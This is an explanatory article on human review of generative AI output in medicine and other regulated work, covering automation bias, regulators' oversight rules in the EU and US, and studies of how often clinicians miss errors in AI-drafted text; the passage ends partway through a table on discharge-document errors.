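# Human Oversight of Generative AI in Regulated Work, and the Role of Safety Culture

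## What is human-in-the-loop oversight, and why is generative AI hard to check?

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that a person must review or approve each output of an AI system before it takes effect. The phrase comes from control engineering, where a loop is the cycle of measuring a process, deciding on a correction and applying it. A human is in the loop when the cycle cannot finish without that person's action. Hospitals, drug makers, law firms, banks and public bodies now apply the idea to generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, and especially to large language models (LLMs), which write text. These organisations work in regulated settings, where the law or a regulator determines who may make decisions, what the organisation must record and who is responsible for errors.

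Human-in-the-loop oversight is most developed in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) cites an American Medical Association study in which two thirds of health care professionals reported using AI in their work, and many of them called for closer oversight of it.

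### From a patient's message to a signed reply

Suppose a patient started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure tablet, three weeks ago and now messages the clinic through its online portal. The patient reports a dry cough and some lip swelling that they noticed yesterday, and asks whether to keep taking the tablets. The clinic's record software sends the message to an LLM, along with standing instructions and parts of the medical record, such as the medication list and the last few notes. The model builds a reply by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next. Seconds later, a draft appears below the patient's message in a clinician's inbox. It is courteous, explains that a dry cough is a common side effect of such drugs, advises the patient to continue taking 20 mg a day, and offers an appointment next week.

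The draft has two errors. It gives the wrong dose (the prescribed dose is 10 mg), and it omits the patient's swollen lips. In a patient on lisinopril, swollen lips can be the start of angioedema, a swelling that may close the airway, so the patient needs an urgent call.

People can stop this reply at several points. Before the model drafts anything, the clinic's managers decide which messages it receives, and they can hold back any that mention swelling or chest pain. At the inbox, the clinician acts as the reviewer, the person who checks an AI output and can accept, change or reject it. The last chance to stop the reply is before the clinician signs and sends it. After that, it is in the record as the clinician's own advice, and the clinician can only telephone the patient and may not reach them before they take the next tablet.

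### Forms of oversight

The clinic in this example reviews every output. Some radiologists do the same with PI-RADSAI, a system that assesses prostate MRI scans. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, describes how they confirm, modify or reject each assessment, using patient information that the algorithm lacks. Reviewing every output is human-in-the-loop oversight in the strict sense, and it is labor-intensive because the human work grows with the number of outputs.

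A clinic could instead send the replies and have a clinician read a sample of them afterwards. Sampling gives an estimate of how often the system errs, but the review comes too late for a patient who has already received a wrong reply. A small sample can also miss rare errors. If one reply in a hundred is wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 60 percent chance of containing no wrong replies. The clinician would have to read about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

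In review on escalation, a person sees only the doubtful cases. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, an analysis of how EU law applies to medical software, examines a prostate MRI system that rules out disease in some scans by itself and sends uncertain ones to manual review. Staff must also refer a case to a radiologist and document the reason if the image is poor or the output does not fit the scan. A wrong output goes unreviewed if neither the system nor staff flag it.

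In the loosest form of oversight, the AI acts without prior approval while a person watches figures such as complaints or emergency visits and can step in or switch the system off. Arrangements in which the AI acts while a person monitors, samples or intervenes are usually called human on the loop. Some writers add human in command, meaning that people decide whether and when to use a system at all. *Implementation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Translation Into Health Care Practice*, a scoping review, treats human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command as analogous names for human oversight. The differences matter for the patient with swollen lips, because only a check before sending can stop the reply from reaching them.

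### Why generated text is harder to check than a score or an alarm

A sepsis alarm gives a nurse one claim to check, that the patient may have a dangerous infection. The nurse can go to the bedside, take the patient's temperature and blood pressure, and ask for a blood test. The hospital can count how many alarms were right and how many were wrong. A conventional risk score is a single number, and the software always returns the same number for the same patient data.

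The lisinopril reply makes perhaps ten claims in a hundred words, covering the drug, the dose, the cause of the cough, the urgency and the next appointment. To check it fully, the clinician has to compare each claim with a different part of the record or with medical knowledge. Even if every claim had a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, about one such reply in ten would contain an error.

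The error also appears among true statements. For example, a contract summary can do everything a partner asked for but misstate one date. Designers of AI tests have had to allow for this. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test of legal work in which three AI judges mark each document against a list of criteria. The firm gives a task no credit if the document contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented or false statement of fact, even if it meets every criterion.

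An LLM's fluency removes a cue that readers use to spot uncertainty. When a junior doctor is unsure, the note often shows it through a gap, a question mark or a vague phrase. An LLM can state the wrong dose as confidently as the right one. A reviewer also cannot safely assume that a draft that gets the hard parts right will get the easy parts right. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they succeed at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A draft may explain the pharmacology of the cough correctly and get the dose wrong.

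Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is nothing on the page to check. The clinician will notice that the draft doesn't mention the lips only by carefully reading the patient's message, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save. Ideally, the clinician would read the message first, before the draft has framed the problem as a cough.

Finally, the same input can give different outputs. At each step an LLM assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text, and the software usually picks one of them at random. A setting called temperature controls how much these picks can vary from the most likely fragment. Two patients who send the same question may therefore receive different advice, and a good draft for one does not guarantee a good draft for the other. This variation averages out over thousands of questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*,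 repeated their test of factual knowledge ten times on a sample of models and found that the overall scores barely changed. But a clinician checks one draft at a time and so cannot rely on that average.

### How often current models guess

Better models still make factual errors. Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted to not knowing, which the firm calls the hallucination rate. The table combines October figures from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

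| Model | Date of report | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 28 October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort (Google) | 28 October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort (Anthropic) | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort (OpenAI) | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 59% |

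The current version of the test has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, health and law among them. Each calls for a short, exact answer. One example in the paper by Jackson and colleagues asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The graders count 24.8 as correct, 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect, while a reply that the model cannot be certain without a source counts as no attempt. With *i* incorrect answers, *p* partial answers and *a* abstentions,

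guessing rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of all answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly, and its 11 percent rate applies only to the other 42 percent, so it gave wrong answers to between 4 and 5 percent of all questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79 percent correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 12 percent of its answers were wrong. Fable therefore gave the most correct answers but also more than twice as many wrong ones as Carbon. A clinic choosing a model for drafting might reasonably prefer the one that more often leaves a gap, since a reviewer can see that something is missing.

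The test measures recall under severe conditions. The models have no search tool or documents, and the designers picked questions that only an expert could answer. A drafting tool in a clinic has part of the patient's record in its input and mostly handles more ordinary matters. Its error rate could be far lower, and its errors may be of another kind, such as misreading a note. The test also does not cover omissions or long replies, and Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their groupings of models to question sets of different difficulty. A narrower finding does carry over: although every model is told to answer only if confident, several of the strongest give a wrong answer instead of declining on half or more of the questions they fail to get right. An oversight scheme that relies on the model to flag uncertain answers will miss many of these errors.

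### Automation bias, and what aviation and process control already knew

Supervising a machine that is usually right was difficult before generative AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial process control, where operators monitored automated plants. She observed that designers automated the work because they considered people unreliable, but left people the tasks that no one knew how to automate, including taking over when the automation failed. The operators were out of practice because the machine did the routine work. They also monitored poorly, because even a motivated person cannot keep close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also described a problem that applies directly to LLMs. If a computer decides faster than its operator and weighs more factors, the operator cannot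 follow each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

This problem is called automation bias, a term from 1990s research on airline cockpits. It is the tendency to follow automated output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, where people act on wrong output, as when the clinician signs the reply with 20 mg in it. It also leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the AI did not raise it, as when the clinician never thinks about the lips. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and attributed both errors largely to attention. People check the raw information less often when an aid is usually right, especially when other tasks compete for their time. Experts were as prone to the bias as novices, and neither training nor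 instructions reliably prevented it, which counts against any policy that only reminds clinicians to read carefully.

People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject or over-correct algorithmic output even when it is right. The term comes from forecasting experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often abandoned it, even though it still outperformed them. Similarly, a clinician who has caught one wrong dose in a draft may start rewriting good drafts and may introduce new errors.

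The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects, and the residual error rate is the share of all outputs that are still wrong after review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. A reviewer with a detection rate of 60 percent corrects 30 and lets 20 through, which leaves a residual error rate of 2 percent if the reviewer introduces no new errors. Now suppose a better model produces only 25 wrong drafts per 1,000, but the reviewer becomes less vigilant because errors are rarer, and the detection rate falls to 20 percent. The reviewer still lets 20 wrong drafts through. These figures are invented, but Bainbridge described the mechanism, and experiments with planted errors confirm that clinicians do let wrong drafts through.

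### Conditions for effective oversight

The presence of a qualified person guarantees little if attention fails in predictable ways, as Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in a 2026 commentary in npj Digital Medicine. According to the summary in Duke Health's *Comment*, they say reviewers need four things for human judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, enough time to judge its output, the authority to disagree with it, and a practical way to step in. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* lists closely matching conditions in more technical terms: epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

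In the lisinopril case, the clinician would need to know which parts of the record the software passed to the model, because a dose change noted elsewhere could not have shaped the draft. The clinician also needs time. Checking 40 drafts takes 20 minutes at 30 seconds each and 80 minutes at two minutes each. Clinics often adopt drafting tools to save time, and careful checking uses up some of the time saved.

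Authority means that the reviewer may overrule the AI without having to justify that choice more than they would justify accepting its output. Whether staff use this authority depends in part on safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in daily work. The ability to intervene depends on practical means, such as a button that discards the draft, a telephone number for the patient, and someone who can switch the tool off when the same fault occurs twice. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions write down these arrangements, including who reviews, when, with what information and how they document the review. Without these arrangements, a process with a human formally in the loop may remain "substantively machine-led", as *Beyond Automation* puts it.

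Other critics doubt that better conditions for the individual reviewer are enough. In a Lancet Viewpoint, *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call human-in-the-loop oversight "symbolic reassurance". Part of their argument would apply even in a clinic that met all four conditions, because some harms fall on particular groups of patients and a lone reviewer would miss them. If drafts for patients with limited English left out warnings slightly more often, someone would have to compare hundreds of drafts to notice. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II goes further. According to The Regulatory Review, he thinks oversight of medical AI already relies too much on individual clinicians, and he urges policymakers to give them a smaller part in it.

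## What do regulators require of the human reviewer?

Most rules on human oversight require an organisation to have a qualified person review the AI's output before it takes effect, and to give that person the power to reject it. Few require evidence that the reviewer catches errors. A reviewer can be licensed, trained and able to override the AI, and still sign the reply that wrongly tells the lisinopril patient to take 20 mg.

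Such evidence takes effort to collect, because an approval log shows what the reviewer changed but not the errors the reviewer missed. A clinician who corrects 5 drafts in 100 has a detection rate of 100 percent if only those 5 were wrong, but 25 percent if 20 were. To measure the rate, the clinic would have to plant known errors among the drafts or have someone else check a sample of approved replies against the patients' records. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum detection rate, but they differ in how close they come to requiring one.

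| Rule | What the human must do, or be able to do | Evidence that reviewers catch errors |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand, override and stop a high-risk system | No set measure, though oversight must be effective |
| EU data protection law after the SCHUFA ruling | Take the decision in substance | None specified |
| California SB 1120 | Decide whether care is medically necessary | Periodic review of the tool only |
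| California AB 3030 | Read and review a message to a patient | None |
| US FDA exemption for decision support | Be able to review the basis of a recommendation | Usability testing in some cases |
| EU draft Annex 22 on drug manufacturing | Take responsibility for the output | Monitoring of the reviewer in some cases |

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main oversight duties only to high-risk systems, a legal class that includes AI for credit scoring, hiring and many medical devices. It divides these duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its work.

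Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. These safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

If the clinic's drafting tool were a high-risk system, Article 14 would require the provider to enable the clinician to understand what the tool can and cannot do, including which parts of the record it reads, and to notice when it malfunctions. The clinician would also have to be able to interpret the drafts correctly, discard or change any of them, stop the tool safely, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. But the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed showed that awareness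 does little to reduce this bias.

A system can have all these features on paper and still be hard to oversee. The compliance guide *EU AI Act human oversight* lists typical failures. Warnings about anomalies may go into a log that the overseer never opens. An override may need a superior's approval, or leave no record. An explanation may require knowledge that the overseer lacks, so the guide recommends testing explanations on the people who will oversee the system.

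The Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for one use. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border work. If each reviewer caught 60 percent of false matches and their misses were unrelated, the pair would catch 84 percent. But two people looking at the same misleading pair of photographs will tend to make the same mistake, so the real gain is probably smaller, and the Act does not require anyone to measure it.

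Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises Article 26(2) as requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also give these people the necessary support. Article 26 further requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend use if they have reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk. Otherwise they may organise the work as they like. A hospital that names a trained doctor as overseer but allows only 30 seconds per draft has arguably failed to provide support, but Article 26 gives no figure for review time or caseload. The provider can design a good interface but cannot control how many drafts the doctor has to review.

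*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how a company could prove that its oversight works. One option is a checklist confirming that the manual warns of automation bias, the screen has an override button and the stop function works. Another is an experiment in which typical users review outputs that contain known errors. Article 14 does not prescribe either. A regulator has grounds to ask for the experiment because oversight must be effective, and a person who misses most errors is hardly overseeing the system effectively. But a provider that submits only the checklist can reply that Article 14 requires it to enable oversight, and that the override button and stop function do so.

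### Later dates, and the tools that the AI Act leaves out

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and the Council postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Their reasons included the late arrival of technical standards, which would set out in detail how providers can comply. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products such as medical devices. The amendments are in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

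Many generative tools will remain outside the high-risk class even then. A system can fall into the class if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. It can also do so if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes judging a person's creditworthiness, screening job applicants, sorting emergency calls and helping a court interpret the law. A chatbot that a law firm uses to draft contracts meets neither condition. An ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, will usually fall outside the class too if it only records and summarises.

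Whether the lisinopril tool counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its provider declares. It is probably not a device if it is sold as a writing aid that turns a clinician's decisions into polite messages, but it probably is one if it is sold as software that advises on whether a patient should continue a drug. EU device law usually requires an outside assessment for software of the second kind. Providers therefore have a reason to describe their products modestly, even though the same model could write the same wrong dose in either case.

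Two exceptions narrow the class further. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for someone's assessment or improves work that someone has already finished. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but must document that decision and register the system. The European Union's 2026 amendments simplified the registration and narrowed the definition of a safety component, which no longer includes AI whose only purpose is to assist users, save time or add convenience. A drafting tool inside a larger medical product could fit that description.

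For tools outside the high-risk class, the main staff duty in the Act is Article 4, on AI literacy, which is the only training duty that applies to most drafting tools. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty, and since July 2026 they only have to take measures that support the development of that understanding. A clinic could probably comply by offering a course, whether or not its clinicians could find a wrong dose afterwards. The amendments also postponed Articles 14 and 26.

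### When the human decision is a formality

EU data protection law already restricts decisions that people make in name only. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that the person has explicitly consented to and decisions necessary for a contract with them, but in both cases the organisation must still let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

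An obvious way around Article 22 is to have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a related arrangement on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender turned down an applicant after receiving an unfavourable score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but kept secret how it weighted the factors. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

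The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the agency would have had no decision to explain to applicants, and the lender, which did make a decision, could not have explained the score.

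The ruling suggests that adding a formal human step does not remove a decision from Article 22 when the software's output determines the outcome. How far this extends is less clear, because the Court did not consider a loan officer who reads each file carefully and usually agrees with the score, and it did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "drawing strongly" on it. European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

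A court could look for evidence in how often reviewers override the software, but that figure is hard to interpret on its own. If a system is right 97 times in 100, a perfect reviewer overrides it 3 times and a reviewer who never reads the file overrides it 0 times. Someone has to know which three cases were wrong to tell the two reviewers apart.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar idea to health insurance. Insurers use software to decide whether to pay for a treatment that a doctor has requested, and they often refuse because they find that the treatment is not medically necessary. The law lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, make that finding. This reviewer must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. AI may not deny, delay or modify care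 on grounds of medical necessity.

SB 1120 also requires insurers to review the tool's performance and outcomes periodically and to open it to inspection by the state regulator. These provisions produce evidence about the software, but they do not require insurers to check whether their physicians notice its errors. An inspector could learn a good deal about that by comparing the tool's recommendations with the physicians' decisions and with later appeals.

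### When review earns an exemption

Another Californian law, AB 3030, also in force since January 2025, covers a situation almost identical to the lisinopril case. It applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must include instructions for contacting a human health care provider and a notice that AI generated it. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as is any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed before it goes out.

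AB 3030 doesn't define what counts as a review. A clinician who reads the draft once and clicks send seems to qualify for the exemption from the notice, just as one who opens the patient's message, compares the dose with the prescription and notices that the draft doesn't mention the lips does. The first clinician's patient is worse off in at least one respect than if nobody had reviewed the reply, because without the notice they have no prompt to double-check a dose that looks odd. The AI Act has a comparable exception. Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

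In US device law the possibility of human review earns a much larger exemption. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document of 29 January, explains how the agency reads the four criteria in the statute. Software escapes device regulation under this provision only if it meets all of them:

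1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA adds that it must not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
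4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about a patient.

The fourth criterion makes the exemption depend on the reviewer. Congress in effect accepted the clinician's judgement in place of the FDA's examination of the product, provided the clinician can see the basis for the advice. Software that advises patients directly cannot qualify, because no professional reviews the advice before the patient acts on it.

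The FDA argues that automation bias grows in urgent situations because the clinician has less time to consider other information. It concludes that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, since a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice.

The FDA took much the same position in its 2022 guidance but attached it to a different part of the statute. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the reference to automation bias has moved to the fourth criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a similar move for the limit on time-critical software and notes that the agency still has not defined when a decision is time-critical. The new arrangement is easier to defend because the problem with urgency is that it prevents review.

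In the FDA's examples, a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart disease from blood pressure, smoking history and similar data can avoid device regulation. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours remains a device, as does software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke. The lisinopril draft is hard to classify under this scheme because routine portal messages are generally not urgent, and the tool's maker would describe its purpose that way. But the message about swollen lips is urgent, and the clinician may give it the same time and attention as routine mail.

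The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the software. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data. In one of the FDA's examples, software recommends follow-up after a mammogram. The clinician has enough time and training, but the software remains a device because the developer has not disclosed which information it takes from the record or which variables drove the recommendation. Another program, which ranks treatments for depression, fails the criterion because the clinician cannot read the full clinical studies behind the ranking.

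Both products fail because they do not supply enough information. Clinicians could still accept wrong advice from a product that supplied all the required information. The guidance comes close to testing for this in only one sentence, which says that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Such testing could include planted errors, but the FDA does not require them or set a result that clinicians must achieve.

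LLMs pose another problem for the fourth criterion. When software matches a patient's data to a published guideline, a clinician can read the guideline on which the recommendation is based. An LLM can display a guideline and a fluent explanation without having derived its answer from either. Drapeau (2026) makes this point about drug manufacturing in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, arguing that a model asked to explain its reasoning produces more output, which may not describe the computation that led to the answer. The clinician can still usefully check the recommendation against the guideline, but that checks only the answer and gives no assurance about its basis. Covington lists AI among the subjects that the new guidance does not address. The FDA mentions it only as one of several methods that a developer might summarise for users.

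### Drug manufacturing and draft Annex 22

European regulators of drug manufacturing have gone furthest towards having the human reviewer tested. Their rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) govern how companies make medicines and keep records of the process. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on a new AI annex to these rules.

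PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* would exclude generative AI and LLMs from critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These applications could use only models that stay fixed during use and always return the same output for the same input. An LLM could still help with less critical work, such as drafting a general training handout, provided that people with adequate qualifications and training are responsible for ensuring that its output suits the purpose. The draft calls this arrangement "human in the loop".

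One reason for the exclusion is that manufacturers must show that a system will keep performing as it did in testing. Drapeau lists several obstacles to showing this for LLMs, besides their variable output. The manufacturer usually cannot find out whether its test cases were in the model's training data, so a good score may reflect memorization. It also may not notice when an outside supplier changes the model, in which case earlier test results may no longer apply.

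Two clauses deal with the reviewer's own performance. Clause 3.3 applies when a model informs a person's decision and the company has tested the model less thoroughly because that person is involved. The company must then describe the operator's responsibility, and the operator's training and consistent performance "should be monitored like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 adds that the company should keep records, and that critical uses may need a review or test of every output. In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes this as a trade in which the company tests the model less but has to monitor the person. Bhandari considers monitoring the harder part, since most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

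The trade has two weaknesses. First, an operator who approves everything is perfectly consistent, so a company that measured only consistency would not learn how often operators catch errors. Second, the clauses come from a document about fixed, predictable models. Manufacturers using LLMs in non-critical work may consider the same principles "where applicable", so monitoring is close to optional for the technology whose errors are hardest to predict.

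Still, the comparison with other manual processes could be useful. Under existing EU rules for sterile medicines, people who inspect vials by eye must requalify at least once a year on samples from the manufacturer's collection of known defects. The tests must take account of worst-case conditions such as fatigue. Drapeau proposes a similar approach to AI review. Reviewers would have to find a fabricated reference, an unsupported claim about the cause of a fault, or an altered fact under realistic time pressure, and would qualify only for a particular system, version and task. Such tests need to be fairly large to measure detection rates precisely. If a reviewer finds 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 78 to 97 percent.

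Clause 4.3 would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If staff misclassify 3 in 100 manufacturing faults, the model could misclassify no more than 3 in 100. The company would therefore have to know how often its staff make these mistakes, and Drapeau writes that most organisations have never measured this. The requirement applies to the model, so a company could satisfy it without measuring how well the reviewer and the model perform together.

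Even a diligent reviewer can miss a problem by checking outputs one at a time, as a case from Bhandari's practice shows. A drug company used an AI tool to classify the risk of manufacturing faults, and its quality team approved each classification. Each looked reasonable, and the company did not notice that one site never received a high rating until it compared several months of results by site. The tool was trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The site's reports lacked words such as "sterile", so the tool rated serious faults as low or medium. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on. A test with planted errors might also have missed the problem unless it included packaging errors.

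So far, regulators have acted more against missing review than against poor review. In April 2026, according to Drapeau, the FDA sent a drug manufacturer a warning letter with a separate section on inappropriate use of AI. The company had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate checks by its quality unit, the department responsible for approving them under US rules. An inspector can establish from the files that nobody reviewed a document properly, but showing that a reviewer missed an error they should have found would take more work.

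The ban on generative AI in critical applications may not last. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and at a meeting in February 2026 industry associations asked for a way to use LLMs in critical applications under a risk-based framework, according to notes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. According to its *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), EMA asked experts how far guardrails, meaning technical safeguards around a model, can prevent or detect invented data. It also asked what human oversight is still necessary with guardrails in place, whether that oversight is sufficient, and whether some critical decisions would remain unsafe under any combination of guardrails and oversight.

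Annex 22 is not yet final. In February, EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting of regulators on 16 June, put publication in early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, when Bhandari's column appeared in Pharmaceutical Online, so the ban and the clauses on monitoring reviewers could change before they take effect.

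## How often do clinicians miss errors in AI-drafted text?

Clinicians miss a large share of the errors in AI drafts, and the share varies by type of error. In a simulation using draft replies to patients, physicians missed about two thirds of the errors researchers had planted. In a live trial with discharge documents, doctors removed most of the statements the model had invented but left in most of the abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Few other studies give a detection rate. Most report how much clinicians edited, which is easier to measure but doesn't show how many errors they missed.

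### Planted errors in replies to patients

Joshua Biro and colleagues at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory published the simulation in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, which they could edit before "sending".

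Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis.

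In diabetic ketoacidosis, a severe shortage of insulin makes the body burn fat instead of sugar, and acids build up in the blood. It causes vomiting and stomach pain, as a stomach bug does, but also thirst, frequent urination and deep, fast breathing. It can be fatal without prompt hospital treatment. A correct edit would have deleted the advice about a virus and told the parents to take the child to an emergency department immediately. Ideally the physician would also have telephoned, since parents may not open a portal message for hours. As with the swollen lips in the lisinopril case, the physician could find the problem only by reading the patient's message, because the draft's advice was appropriate for a stomach virus.

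Only 5 of the 20 physicians flagged this error. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to sufficiently address the problem in each of the four erroneous drafts. On average, physicians missed 66.6 percent of these drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's human factors centre, as saying that 75 percent of physicians miss the error. That figure matches the miss rate for the most frequently missed error rather than the average across all four.

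Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts without any edits. At least 65 percent failed to correct each error, so at least 20 percent must have edited the draft, perhaps for tone or length, but overlooked the error or only partly fixed it.

In a survey after the task, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that seeing many good drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, the same mechanism Bainbridge described in process control.

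These estimates are rough because the simulation had only 20 participants. The detection rate for the ketoacidosis message was 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 49 percent. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the simulation also can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

### Discharge documents in a children's emergency department

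*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint posted on medRxiv in October 2026, reports a trial that examined errors a model made in real work. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. Staff prepared discharge documents for one group from a standard template, and for the other by editing a draft from an open-weight LLM that ran on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI-assisted documents.

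The study mainly tested whether families would understand the documents better, and they did not. The researchers also compared the drafts with the final documents and counted the clinicians' corrections.

| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected by clinicians | Reached the final document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition without support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 (18%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 (73%) |

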